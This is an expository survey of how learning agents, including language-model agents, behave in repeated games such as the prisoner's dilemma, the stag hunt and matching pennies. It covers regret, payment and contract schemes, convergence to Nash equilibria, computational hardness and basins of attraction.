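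If the agents both play the copy of A in half of the rounds and both play the copy of B in the other half, each averages 0.9. An agent that always played A instead would have matched its partner only half the time and averaged 0.5, so neither agent has regret. Each could have gained 0.1 a round by replacing each copy with its original, but regret only compares an agent's record with playing a single action in every round. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without regret cannot keep cooperating, because defecting is a single action that beats cooperating in every round.

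Most practical learners would not get stuck like this. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a large class of no-regret algorithms abandons strictly dominated actions in two-player games. In the long run these algorithms choose only near-best responses to the partner's average past play, and a strictly dominated action is never close to a best response. Multiplicative weights also abandons them, because the weight of A steadily outgrows the weight of its copy. But an evaluator who knows only that two agents have low regret can't conclude that they have stopped playing dominated actions.

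### Making the wanted action dominant

If learners reliably find dominant actions, a designer can try to make the wanted action dominant. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), a paper that dates from 2004, studies how much this costs an outsider who can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. The players believe the outsider will pay, and it can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anybody. *k* is the amount it actually has to pay when everyone behaves as intended.

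In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it uses the fast provider alone and 4 if it uses the slow one alone, but if both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outsider wants them to use different providers. It promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now a dominant strategy for agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2, so they use different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

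The stag hunt has an equally cheap solution, which works like insurance. If an outsider promises just over 2 to anyone who hunts stag alone, an agent whose partner hunts hare gets slightly more from stag than the 2 it would get from hare. An agent whose partner hunts stag still prefers 4 to 3. Stag is now dominant, so both agents hunt it, and the outsider never pays because nobody hunts alone. The threshold p*, which was 2/3 without the promise, no longer matters, because stag is the better choice however likely the partner is to hunt it.

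In the prisoner's dilemma the outsider does have to pay. A cooperator whose partner also cooperates gives up 2 by not defecting, so the promise has to cover 2 for each agent in exactly the outcome the outsider wants. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to implement an outcome $z$ costs

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\,\bigl[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\bigr],$$

the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone. For mutual cooperation this is 2 + 2 = 4 per round, which happens to equal the amount by which cooperation raises the agents' combined earnings, from 2 to 6. For any Nash equilibrium the sum is zero, and for any other outcome it is positive. The pure equilibria of a game are therefore exactly the outcomes that a trusted outsider can secure for free.

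The outsider's promise to lone stag hunters costs nothing if the players work out at once that stag is dominant. Learners take time to find this out, especially when the promise is barely more than 2. If a lone stag hunter gets 2.1, stag beats hare by only 0.1 when the partner hunts hare, and the regret bound for multiplicative weights still allows hare in about 12% of 10,000 rounds. Raising the promise to 3 makes the margin at least 1 and lowers that limit to 1.2%. The outsider then pays each agent at most 0.035 per round on average. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that when the outsider knows only that the agents have low regret, no fixed total budget is enough to steer every such group to a chosen equilibrium, though the average payment per round can shrink to zero.

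### Penalties and contracts

A fine of just over 2 for every defection would also make cooperating dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent would be fined once both cooperated, so fines require smaller transfers than rewards here, but they need an authority that can reduce an agent's payoff. A contract gives the agents this power over each other.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward between the agents depending on what they do. It takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still choose any action afterwards, but the transfers happen automatically. In the running prisoner's dilemma, they could agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5:

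| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is dominant under the contract, so both agents should sign: they can expect 3 with it and 1 without it. The earlier penalty of 2.5 removed only greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator. Here the 2.5 goes to the cooperator, which also removes fear, the incentive to defect in case the other agent does.

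| Way to make cooperating dominant | Size in the running game | Paid if both cooperate | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from an outsider | Just over 2 per cooperator | Just over 4 in total | A trusted payer with funds |
| Fine | Just over 2 per defection | Nothing | An authority that can collect |
| Contract | Just over 2 from a lone defector to the cooperator | Nothing | Consent, and automatic transfers |

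Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight reinforcement learners on five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation at every group size. Agents trained separately defected, as did agents that could give each other reward but could not commit to it in advance. Gifts without commitment do not change the equilibria, because a selfish agent has no reason to hand over reward once its partner has acted.

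Contracts were harder to learn in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. The agents could agree to pay for each piece of waste removed, but ordinary training did poorly with four or eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge a contract's value early in training because they don't yet know how to behave under it. They therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, and only then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. With this change, the agents did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximize the group's total reward.

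The gains from a contract can be very unequal. In the theory, the proposer offers the others just enough to make them indifferent between signing and refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, the proposer could charge its partner a signing fee of 2. The partner would then get 1, the same as under mutual defection, and the proposer would get 5. The guarantee of an efficient outcome also depends on having a single proposer.

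*CoopEval* tested contracts among language-model agents. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winner took effect if everyone accepted it. On a scale where universal defection is 0% and universal cooperation is 100%, average payoffs across four social dilemmas rose from 7% to 80%. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, still had trouble in the stag hunt, possibly because the contracts were too complicated for them. Contracts also leave the agents with a coordination problem in place of the dilemma. No agent can bring a contract into force alone, so rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

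### When agents pay each other

Agents may start paying each other without any designer's help. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies users who let their no-regret agents pay other agents. In the running prisoner's dilemma, one user could have its agent keep defecting while offering the other agent just over 1 to cooperate. The other agent would learn to accept. The payer would get almost 4 and the cooperator slightly more than 1, so both would do better than under mutual defection, but their total of 5 would fall short of the 6 from mutual cooperation. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such one-sided offers do not reliably produce mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as *CoopEval* notes.

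The Q-learners in *History Matters* did better once they could trade. After 5,000 training episodes, each agent had learned to pay one unit to the other on the other's turn, which obliged the other to help under the contract. In larger groups, payments can win over those who would lose from a good collective decision. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, gives an example with five agents who must agree unanimously to leave a default plan. The alternative is worth 17 in total and the default 13, but three agents prefer the default. The agent that gains most pays those three a total of 4, so everyone can accept the change. Kavner proves that under unanimity rules there is always an arrangement of this kind that no group of agents can gain by deviating from.

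Outcomes that help the agents may hurt everyone else. Kolumbus and colleagues find that in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, payments between learning bidders can lead to full collusion. This solves the bidders' social dilemma, since they keep almost all the value, but the seller's revenue shrinks towards zero.

### Enforcement, verification and misjudged payoffs

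All these schemes need someone to guarantee the payments. Christoffersen and colleagues change the agents' rewards directly, so the agents cannot break a contract, and Kavner also assumes enforcement. Agents owned by different companies would need a court, an escrow service or a platform with control over their accounts. A public body could also be the trusted payer. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies k-implementation to transport operators and notes that cities already commit to payments in performance-based transit contracts. If agents doubt that the payer will pay, the promised payment has to be larger. In the stag hunt, if agents think there is only an even chance that the insurance will pay out, the promised payout has to be more than 4 instead of more than 2.

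The enforcer also has to know what the agents did. Suppose a monitor in the prisoner's dilemma catches 90% of defections but wrongly flags 10% of cooperative moves. Defecting raises the chance of a fine by 80 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 2.5 to outweigh the gain of 2. Two agents that always cooperate would each lose about 0.25 per round to false alarms, and they would avoid fines entirely only if monitoring were perfect.

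In games with several steps, an outsider who pays players to influence their choices may never see what some of them would have chosen. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct a stag hunt in which a single player, chosen at random, usually acts alone. Occasionally all the players move in turn, but the round stops as soon as someone chooses hare, so the outsider never learns what the later players would have done. The players can't tell which kind of round they are in. If the outsider rewarded stag in the single-player rounds, it would have to keep paying even after everyone had switched to stag. So while the others hunt hare, it can win over a player only by paying in the rare rounds in which all move in turn and that player goes first. The payment needed grows with the number of players, so no fixed limit on payments per round works for groups of every size.

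The designer may also get the payoffs wrong. Suppose an outsider promises 2.1 to a lone stag hunter, but two hare hunters really get 2.5 each instead of 2. Hunting stag is then no longer dominant, and both hunting hare is an equilibrium again. The promise still helps, because an agent now does better hunting stag if the other is more than about 29% likely to hunt stag, down from 71%. A larger promise would be safer, but if it exceeds 5, two agents that can make a deal would earn more by taking turns hunting stag alone and collecting the payment than by hunting together.

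Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that an outsider could learn the payoffs by watching how no-regret agents respond to payments. Their algorithm keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to make it high. These efforts balance when the payments cancel out the differences between the agent's actions, so the average payments reveal those differences. Simply raising the payment for an action until the agent switches does not work, because earlier payments continue to influence a learner's choices. Ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many rounds, and the outsider pays throughout. The outsider also learns only the payoffs that the agents act on. If an agent's training reward differs from its user's interests, the outsider can use these payoffs to steer the agent but still won't know which outcome is best for the user.

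## Can learning agents be relied on to reach a Nash equilibrium?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof doesn't show players how to find one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recount in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that when computer scientists showed that equilibria can be very hard to compute, economists often replied that the players would get there eventually. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the dominant action and any learner with low regret ends up defecting. In games without a dominant action, learners can fail to reach an equilibrium, even in a game as small as matching pennies.

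### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, where the row agent wants the coins to match and the column agent wants them to differ, the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Let $x$ be the row agent's probability of heads and $y$ the column agent's. Suppose both learn by multiplicative weights, with steps so small that the probabilities change smoothly. Game theorists call this limit the replicator dynamic. Heads earns the row agent $2(2y-1)$ more than tails, and the probabilities change at the rates

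$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

If the column agent favours heads, the row agent shifts towards heads. The column agent then shifts towards tails, the row agent follows, and the cycle repeats. The agents never converge to the equilibrium, because the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant. This product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. If the agents start at $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$, the product is 0.04, and both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

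Real algorithms take steps of finite size, and each step slightly overshoots the closed curve, so the agents spiral away from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, two multiplicative-weights learners that start near the equilibrium double their distance from it about every 139 rounds. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplicative weights and related algorithms move away from equilibrium in this way in a wider class of games that includes matching pennies.

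### Average play and current play

Over a full loop of the replicator dynamic, each agent's probability of heads averages exactly 1/2. The row agent's log odds, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, change at the rate $2(2y-1)$. They return to their starting value after each loop, so $y$ must average 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to $x$. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would wrongly report that the agents had found the equilibrium. An opponent that met the row agent at $x = 0.8$ could win an average of 0.6 per round by showing tails, compared with 0 against a fair coin.

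The average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium for a reason that applies to every two-player zero-sum game. Suppose each agent's regret per round is at most ε. Let $v$ be the row agent's average payoff, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two agents' average strategies.

1. The row agent has low regret, so no strategy earns it more than $v + ε$ against $\bar y$.
2. The column agent's average payoff is $-v$, and it has low regret too, so no strategy of the column agent holds the row agent below $v - ε$ when the row agent plays $\bar x$.
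3. If the agents play $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the row agent therefore gets between $v - ε$ and $v + ε$, and neither agent can gain more than 2ε by switching.

The argument depends on one agent's gain being the other's loss, so it fails in the stag hunt. Suppose two agents hunt stag together in half of the rounds and hare together in the other half. Each earns 3 per round on average, more than the 2 it would have earned by always hunting stag or the 2.5 by always hunting hare, so neither has any regret. Each agent's average strategy is to hunt stag half the time, but two agents that followed it independently would not be in equilibrium, because each would do better by always hunting hare.

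In every game, the joint frequency of play among no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) warns that people often shorten this to the claim that no-regret learning converges to equilibrium in all games. The shortened claim leaves out how weak coarse correlated equilibria can be, and that the agents' strategies may never settle, even when the joint frequency does.

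Last-iterate convergence means that the agents' current strategies approach an equilibrium. A developer who trains an agent and deploys the final version needs this kind of convergence, because the final version does not play the average of all the earlier versions' strategies.

### Games in which current play settles

Many learning rules reach a pure equilibrium in potential games. A game belongs to this class if there is a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly the amount an agent gains or loses whenever that agent alone switches actions. Both running examples have one:

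| Game | Both cooperate or hunt stag | One does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, for example, an agent that leaves its partner hunting stag and hunts hare instead loses 1, and the potential also falls by 1, from −1 to −2. If the agents take turns and switch only when they gain, every switch raises the potential. They can never return to an earlier combination of actions, so they eventually have to stop, and they can only stop at an equilibrium. Matching pennies has no potential, because four profitable switches in a row lead back to the start. When agents share a single reward, that reward is a potential.

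The agents need to avoid switching at the same time. If one agent hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and each always plays the best response to the other's last action, they will swap roles every round forever, with an average payoff of 1.5 each. If each agent instead repeats its previous action half the time, there is a 50% chance each round that exactly one of them switches. Both then hunt stag or both hunt hare, and they continue to do so.

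In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to the learner stops play from spiraling away from the equilibrium. An optimistic learner counts the latest round's payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. In matching pennies, this lets it start to change direction before its opponent does. With the same step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium halves about every 137 rounds instead of doubling every 139.

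Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that optimistic learners converge at this kind of steady percentage rate in harmonic games. A game is harmonic if, with suitable weights, the gains and losses that agents would get from switching alone add up to zero at every combination of actions. When both agents play heads in matching pennies, for example, the column agent would gain 2 by switching and the row agent would lose 2. Harmonic games include every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions, and some games with more players. The theorem requires a small step size and a mild condition on the game. It doesn't cover the stag hunt, because when both agents hunt the stag, each would lose by switching alone.

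The theorem applies only if every agent uses the optimistic method, which is a strong assumption when the agents have different owners. To get convergence, a designer may also have to give up some protection against other opponents. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) study a version of multiplicative weights in which an agent takes a large trial step, checks how the opponent would fare, and then takes a small real step. It converges quickly in two-player zero-sum games if both agents use it. But they prove that it is not a no-regret algorithm, so an agent that uses it has no general guarantee of doing well against an opponent that learns differently.

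### Learners that don't know each other's payoffs

Agents from different companies usually don't know what the others are training for. Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's updates depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Multiplicative weights and ordinary reinforcement learning are both uncoupled. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled dynamic leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Flokas and colleagues point out that no-regret learning therefore can't be guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

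Simple rules that react only to the previous round show the difficulty most clearly. At a pure equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response, and the agents stay there only if each repeats its action. But an agent that doesn't know the others' payoffs can't tell whether they are also playing best responses, so it has to repeat its action whenever its own is a best response, even if theirs are not. Only agents that aren't playing a best response can switch actions, and in some games with three or more players their switches never lead to an equilibrium.

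In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) count all games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no player is indifferent between two of its own actions. When there are many players and each has relatively few actions, almost all of these games are "connected", meaning that from any combination of actions that is not an equilibrium, players can reach every pure equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of players. In a connected game, agents that best-respond but sometimes repeat their previous action are certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually. Potential games are extremely rare in the same count.

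This makes the 2003 result much less discouraging in practice, though only for games with a pure equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues give no bound on how long the agents take. Their count also treats every pattern of preferences as equally likely, which may not be true of the games that AI agents play. If the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the share of connected games stays below one. In a connected game, agents starting from the same point may also reach either a good equilibrium or a bad one, depending on chance.

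### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Even an agent that knew everybody's payoffs could have trouble finding an equilibrium. Suppose two agents have 50 actions each. If we know which actions each agent uses with positive probability, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. But each agent has about $10^{15}$ possible sets of actions, so there are about $10^{30}$ pairs of sets. Some methods are faster than checking every pair, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

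Computer scientists express this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. These are the problems that can be translated into a search through a huge network of one-way roads, where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. You start at a junction with a road out and none in, and look for a junction with no road out. If you keep driving, you must eventually reach one, because the network is finite and you can't enter any junction twice. But the network may have exponentially many junctions, and you may have to drive through most of them.

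Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, even with two players, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that P and PPAD are different, though nobody has proved it.

If simple learners quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, anybody could compute equilibria quickly by simulating them. So if P and PPAD are different, such learners must be slow to reach an equilibrium in some games or never reach one. The same is true of approximate equilibria if the required accuracy increases with the size of the game. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out quickly reaching an equilibrium in a game with two actions each.

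### Games in which no learning rule converges

Even if a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute, learning agents might still reach one after a very long time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is a game in which no learning rule from a broad family converges to the Nash equilibria, however long it runs. Each rule uses the agents' current mixed strategies to determine their next ones. It may use everybody's payoffs and unlimited computing power, but it must be continuous and can't use randomness or remember earlier rounds.

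The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which two players each have three actions. Its equilibria form a six-sided closed loop, while the space of all pairs of mixed strategies is a solid four-dimensional body without holes. A learning rule that drew every starting point steadily onto the loop would in effect shrink the solid body onto the loop without tearing it, which is topologically impossible. Under any learning rule, some play must therefore stay away from the equilibria.

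The theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence. It requires that play can't return to any point outside the equilibria, even with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. A clock hand that moves clockwise and slows to a stop at twelve doesn't meet this definition. It ends at twelve wherever it starts, but a tiny nudge past twelve sends it all the way round again. Biggar and colleagues note that in this same game, some rules do converge in the everyday sense that play always ends at an equilibrium.

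The game is also degenerate, meaning that coincidences in its payoffs create extra ties between best responses. Almost any small change in the payoffs removes these ties. Milionis and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second theorem about approximate equilibria, in which an agent may still gain a little by switching strategies. The theorem covers a range of games around the original one, so it doesn't depend on exact ties, and it allows gains of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In the published version, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) call Nash equilibria "fundamentally incomplete as predictors of long-term player behavior". That is fair as a claim about all games, but randomness is an important exception. A later randomized rule by Hart and Mas-Colell reaches approximate equilibria with near certainty, even though it is uncoupled.

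For exact equilibria, only degenerate games can lack a rule that converges in the demanding sense, since Biggar and colleagues show that every non-degenerate game has one. In one family of such rules, play moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium from every starting point, slowing down near any other equilibrium in its path. Another family divides the space of strategies into slabs containing one equilibrium each. Within each slab, play moves towards the nearest equilibrium, and the directions are blended at the borders to keep the motion continuous.

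These are strange models of learning because they require knowing the equilibria before learning starts. In the stag hunt, a rule of the first kind could move both agents towards hunting stag from any starting strategies. But an agent whose partner almost always hunts hare would then have to hunt stag more and more often, which a self-interested learner has no reason to do because it lowers its payoff.

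Biggar and colleagues also prove that the known families are probably impossible to compute efficiently, even for a single step. If a rule heads straight for one equilibrium, a step from any point gives the direction of a line that contains that equilibrium, and there is a fast way to search a line for equilibria. A fast rule of this kind would therefore find an equilibrium of any game after one step, which would imply the unlikely result that P equals PPAD. A fast rule of the slab kind would have a similarly unlikely consequence, as would any fast rule with an equally fast measure of progress, meaning a number that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium.

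They conjecture that, in general, if every game has a convergent rule whose steps are easy to compute, then P equals PPAD. Easy steps alone don't prove this, because the rule might need exponentially many of them to reach an equilibrium. A proof that treats the rule as a black box and only queries its steps at various points is also unlikely to work. Someone could answer every query with steps from a well-known rule that anyone can compute, then construct a different rule that gives the same answers at those points and converges everywhere else. The answers would therefore give no information about where the equilibria are. The conjecture remained open in a revised version of the paper, and no proof or refutation appears to have followed.

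Biggar and colleagues conclude that game theorists should consider replacing Nash equilibrium as the predicted outcome of a game. They would use the replicator dynamic as the standard model of behaviour and describe a game by where that dynamic leads from each starting point, whether to a single point or a cycle.

### Why learners settle on strict equilibria

An equilibrium is strict if any agent that switched strategies alone would do worse. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is strict, as are both pure equilibria of the stag hunt. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because an agent that randomizes must expect the same payoff from each action it uses.

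Flokas and colleagues study a large family of no-regret algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader, which includes multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, then chooses the mixed strategy with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that discourages it from concentrating on one action too soon. Flokas and colleagues prove that, for learning in continuous time, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if it is strict. Earlier work had proved the converse, that strict equilibria attract nearby play.

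The proof uses each action's running total payoff instead of its probability. As the agents learn, a small region of possible starting totals can stretch and bend, but its volume never changes, because each total grows at the rate of the action's current payoff, which depends only on the other agents' strategies. If an equilibrium that used every action attracted all nearby play, the region would have to shrink towards a point, which is impossible if its volume is constant. The proof needs further steps for mixed equilibria that leave some actions unused.

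A strict equilibrium avoids the problem because the gap between the totals grows without limit. Near the stag equilibrium, the total for stag grows faster than the total for hare by about 1 per unit of time. The probability of hunting stag therefore approaches 1 for every starting point in the cloud, though the totals remain as spread out as before. Near the hare equilibrium, the total for hare grows faster by about 2 per unit of time. At the mixed equilibrium both totals grow at the same rate, but if both agents become slightly more or less likely to hunt stag, one total starts to grow faster and the gap keeps widening.

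Regularized learners in the stag hunt can therefore settle stably only on one of the two pure equilibria, and their starting point helps determine which. In games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, they cannot settle stably. Optimistic learners can still converge in matching pennies because they count the latest payoffs twice, and the theorem does not cover learners that do this.

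Reinforcement learners usually face games with many states, where an action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. In *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) analyse such games for agents that adjust their policies in the direction that seems to raise their own reward. If the agents start close enough to a strict equilibrium, in which each has a fixed action for every state, they converge to it with high probability despite noisy estimates. With a small change to the algorithm, they reach it in a finite number of updates. These results don't guarantee convergence from random starting policies, and they apply to policies stored as tables rather than in neural networks.

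### Agents that predict their partners

The learners described so far react to payoffs without trying to work out the other agent's strategy. A language-model agent might do better by forming a theory of its partner. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied idealized agents that do this in 1993. Each agent starts by assigning a probability to every strategy its partner might follow over the whole repeated game. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the partner play, and always chooses the best strategy for the rest of the game given its current beliefs.

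Kalai and Lehrer proved that such agents come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no agent gives probability zero to anything that can actually happen. It's enough for each agent to give some positive probability, however small, to its partner's real strategy. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt considers only two possibilities, that its partner always hunts stag and that it always hunts hare. If the partner alternates, two rounds rule out both possibilities, and the agent can no longer use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

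*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the proof in two stages. The agents first reach a subjective equilibrium, in which each plays a best response to beliefs that fit everything it observes. Those beliefs may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Two agents might defect forever because each wrongly believes that the other would never reward cooperation, and neither tests that belief. A theorem by Kalai and Lehrer then shows that their play is still close to that of some Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that each agent's choices are independent of the other's reasoning, which may not be true of two copies of the same model.

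The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that agents often can't both learn their partner's strategy and respond optimally to it in every situation that might arise. An agent's best response to what it has learned tends to be a strategy that its partner never considered. In matching pennies, for example, if each agent could predict the other's next coin with certainty, both would expect to win, though only one can.

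Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a related objection in 2001. They proved that rational agents can't all learn to predict each other, whatever learning rules they use, in games like matching pennies where each agent's payoffs include small random differences that the other can't see. When an agent acts on a prediction, it gives its opponent new information, which leads the opponent to change its behaviour, and the prediction fails.

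*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts the Bayesian approach to language models. These models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so the theorem uses a weaker rule. The agent draws one hypothesis about its partner at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to it. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with maximizing expected payoff is at most the probability that two independent draws would give different hypotheses. For an agent that puts 90% probability on one hypothesis and 10% on another, the expected loss is at most 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates.

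Kang proves that two or more agents of this kind will, with probability 1, eventually play in a way that is close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. They need no special training for it. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every agent sees all past actions.
- Each agent chooses from a finite menu of hypotheses, and the menu includes the partner's real strategy.
- Play eventually reveals which hypotheses are right, apart from differences that don't affect the agent's decision.
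- The game is outside a class where learning and optimal play conflict. This excludes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both qualify.

The most questionable assumption is that each agent's menu contains its partner's real strategy. That strategy includes the way the partner learns, so a menu of simple rules such as "always defect" or "retaliate for three rounds" may not contain it. Agents built by different companies would be even less likely to have each other's strategies on their menus. The theorem also avoids Nachbar's objection partly by excluding the games in which that objection is strongest, and it gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

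Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a seller can cheat a buyer on quality. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. One version of the agent chose its actions directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. Another predicted the partner's next move and then responded to it. The third inferred which strategy from a menu the partner was using, and a program then simulated the possible replies and picked the best one.

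| Share of rounds 190–200 that match | Direct choice | Predict next move | Infer strategy and simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, known payoffs | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted cooperative plan, known payoffs | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Prompted cooperative plan, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first row reports an easy test because, in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection and mutual cooperation count equally as success, since both can occur in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The other rows show that an agent has to plan beyond the next move to sustain cooperation. But the simulation program handled much of that planning, so the results are evidence about a model combined with a planner rather than about the model alone. The prompt also described the cooperative plan and told each agent to expect its partner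 to follow it. Without that help, defection by both agents in every round would be just as consistent with the theorem.

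## Which stag hunt equilibrium do reinforcement learners reach?

Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, so each attracts learners that start close enough to it. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. If we know nothing about where the agents start, the size of the stag equilibrium's basin is a natural estimate of how likely they are to end up hunting stag. In the running game, this basin covers between 17% and 30% of all starting points under four common learning rules. Under none of the four does it include the point where both agents choose stag or hare with equal probability, and many neural networks start close to that point.

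### Basins of attraction in the running game

Suppose each agent's starting probability of hunting stag is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If its partner hunts stag with probability $p$, an agent earns $3p - 2$ more from stag than from hare, so it moves towards stag when $p$ is above 2/3 and towards hare when $p$ is below. Both agents start above 2/3 in 1/9 of cases and end up hunting stag. Both start below 2/3 in 4/9 of cases and end up hunting hare. In the remaining 4/9, one agent starts above 2/3 and the other below. The higher probability then falls while the lower one rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses 2/3 first.

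In fictitious play, each agent estimates how often its partner hunts stag, plays the best response to that estimate, and adjusts it after seeing what the partner does. An agent hunts stag only if its estimate is above 2/3. Suppose agent A starts out 90% confident that B will hunt stag, while B is only 40% confident in A. A hunts stag and B hunts hare, so A's confidence falls and B's rises. A's confidence falls to 2/3 before B's rises to it, and from then on both hunt hare. When the two estimates start on opposite sides of 2/3 and the adjustments are small, the agents end at stag only if the higher estimate plus twice the lower one exceeds 2. If the starting estimates are independent and uniformly distributed, this happens in 1/18 of all cases. Both estimates start above 2/3 in another 1/9, so the agents end at stag in 1/6 of cases overall.

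A policy-gradient learner adjusts its own probabilities in the direction that raises its expected payoff. If $x$ and $y$ are the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag and they adjust these directly, then

$$\dot x = 3y - 2, \qquad \dot y = 3x - 2.$$

Adding the two equations shows that the sum $x + y$ changes at the rate $3(x+y) - 4$. It grows if it starts above 4/3 and shrinks if it starts below. The line $x + y = 4/3$ therefore separates the basins, and the learners reach the stag equilibrium from 2/9 of starting points.

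The replicator dynamic, the smooth limit of multiplicative weights, multiplies the first rate by $x(1-x)$ and the second by $y(1-y)$. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated its basins of attraction exactly for a stag hunt with payoffs of 5 for hunting stag together, 4 for hunting hare alone, 2 for hunting hare together and 0 for hunting stag alone. Their result carries over to the running game because the replicator dynamic depends only on the differences between an agent's two payoffs, which in both games are 1 against a stag hunter and 2 against a hare hunter. Doubling both differences would speed up learning without moving the boundary between the basins, which depends only on their ratio.

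The calculation uses a quantity that never changes as the agents learn:

$$\frac{x^2(1-x)}{y^2(1-y)}.$$

At the mixed equilibrium, where both agents hunt stag with probability 2/3, the ratio is 1. Any path that leads into that equilibrium must therefore have a ratio of 1 all along. Apart from the diagonal $x = y$, the only points with this property lie on the curve

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - x + \sqrt{1 + 2x - 3x^2}\right),$$

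which is the boundary between the basins. The area above it, where stag wins, is 0.2636. (The paper's text describes the mixed equilibrium as hunting hare with probability 2/3, but its payoffs and this formula both put it at hunting stag with probability 2/3.)

Most neural-network agents learn by adjusting scores, which a softmax function turns into action probabilities. With two actions, an action's probability $x$ then changes at the rate given by the direct gradient multiplied by the square of $x(1-x)$. In the running game, numerical integration shows that about 30% of starting points lead to the stag equilibrium.

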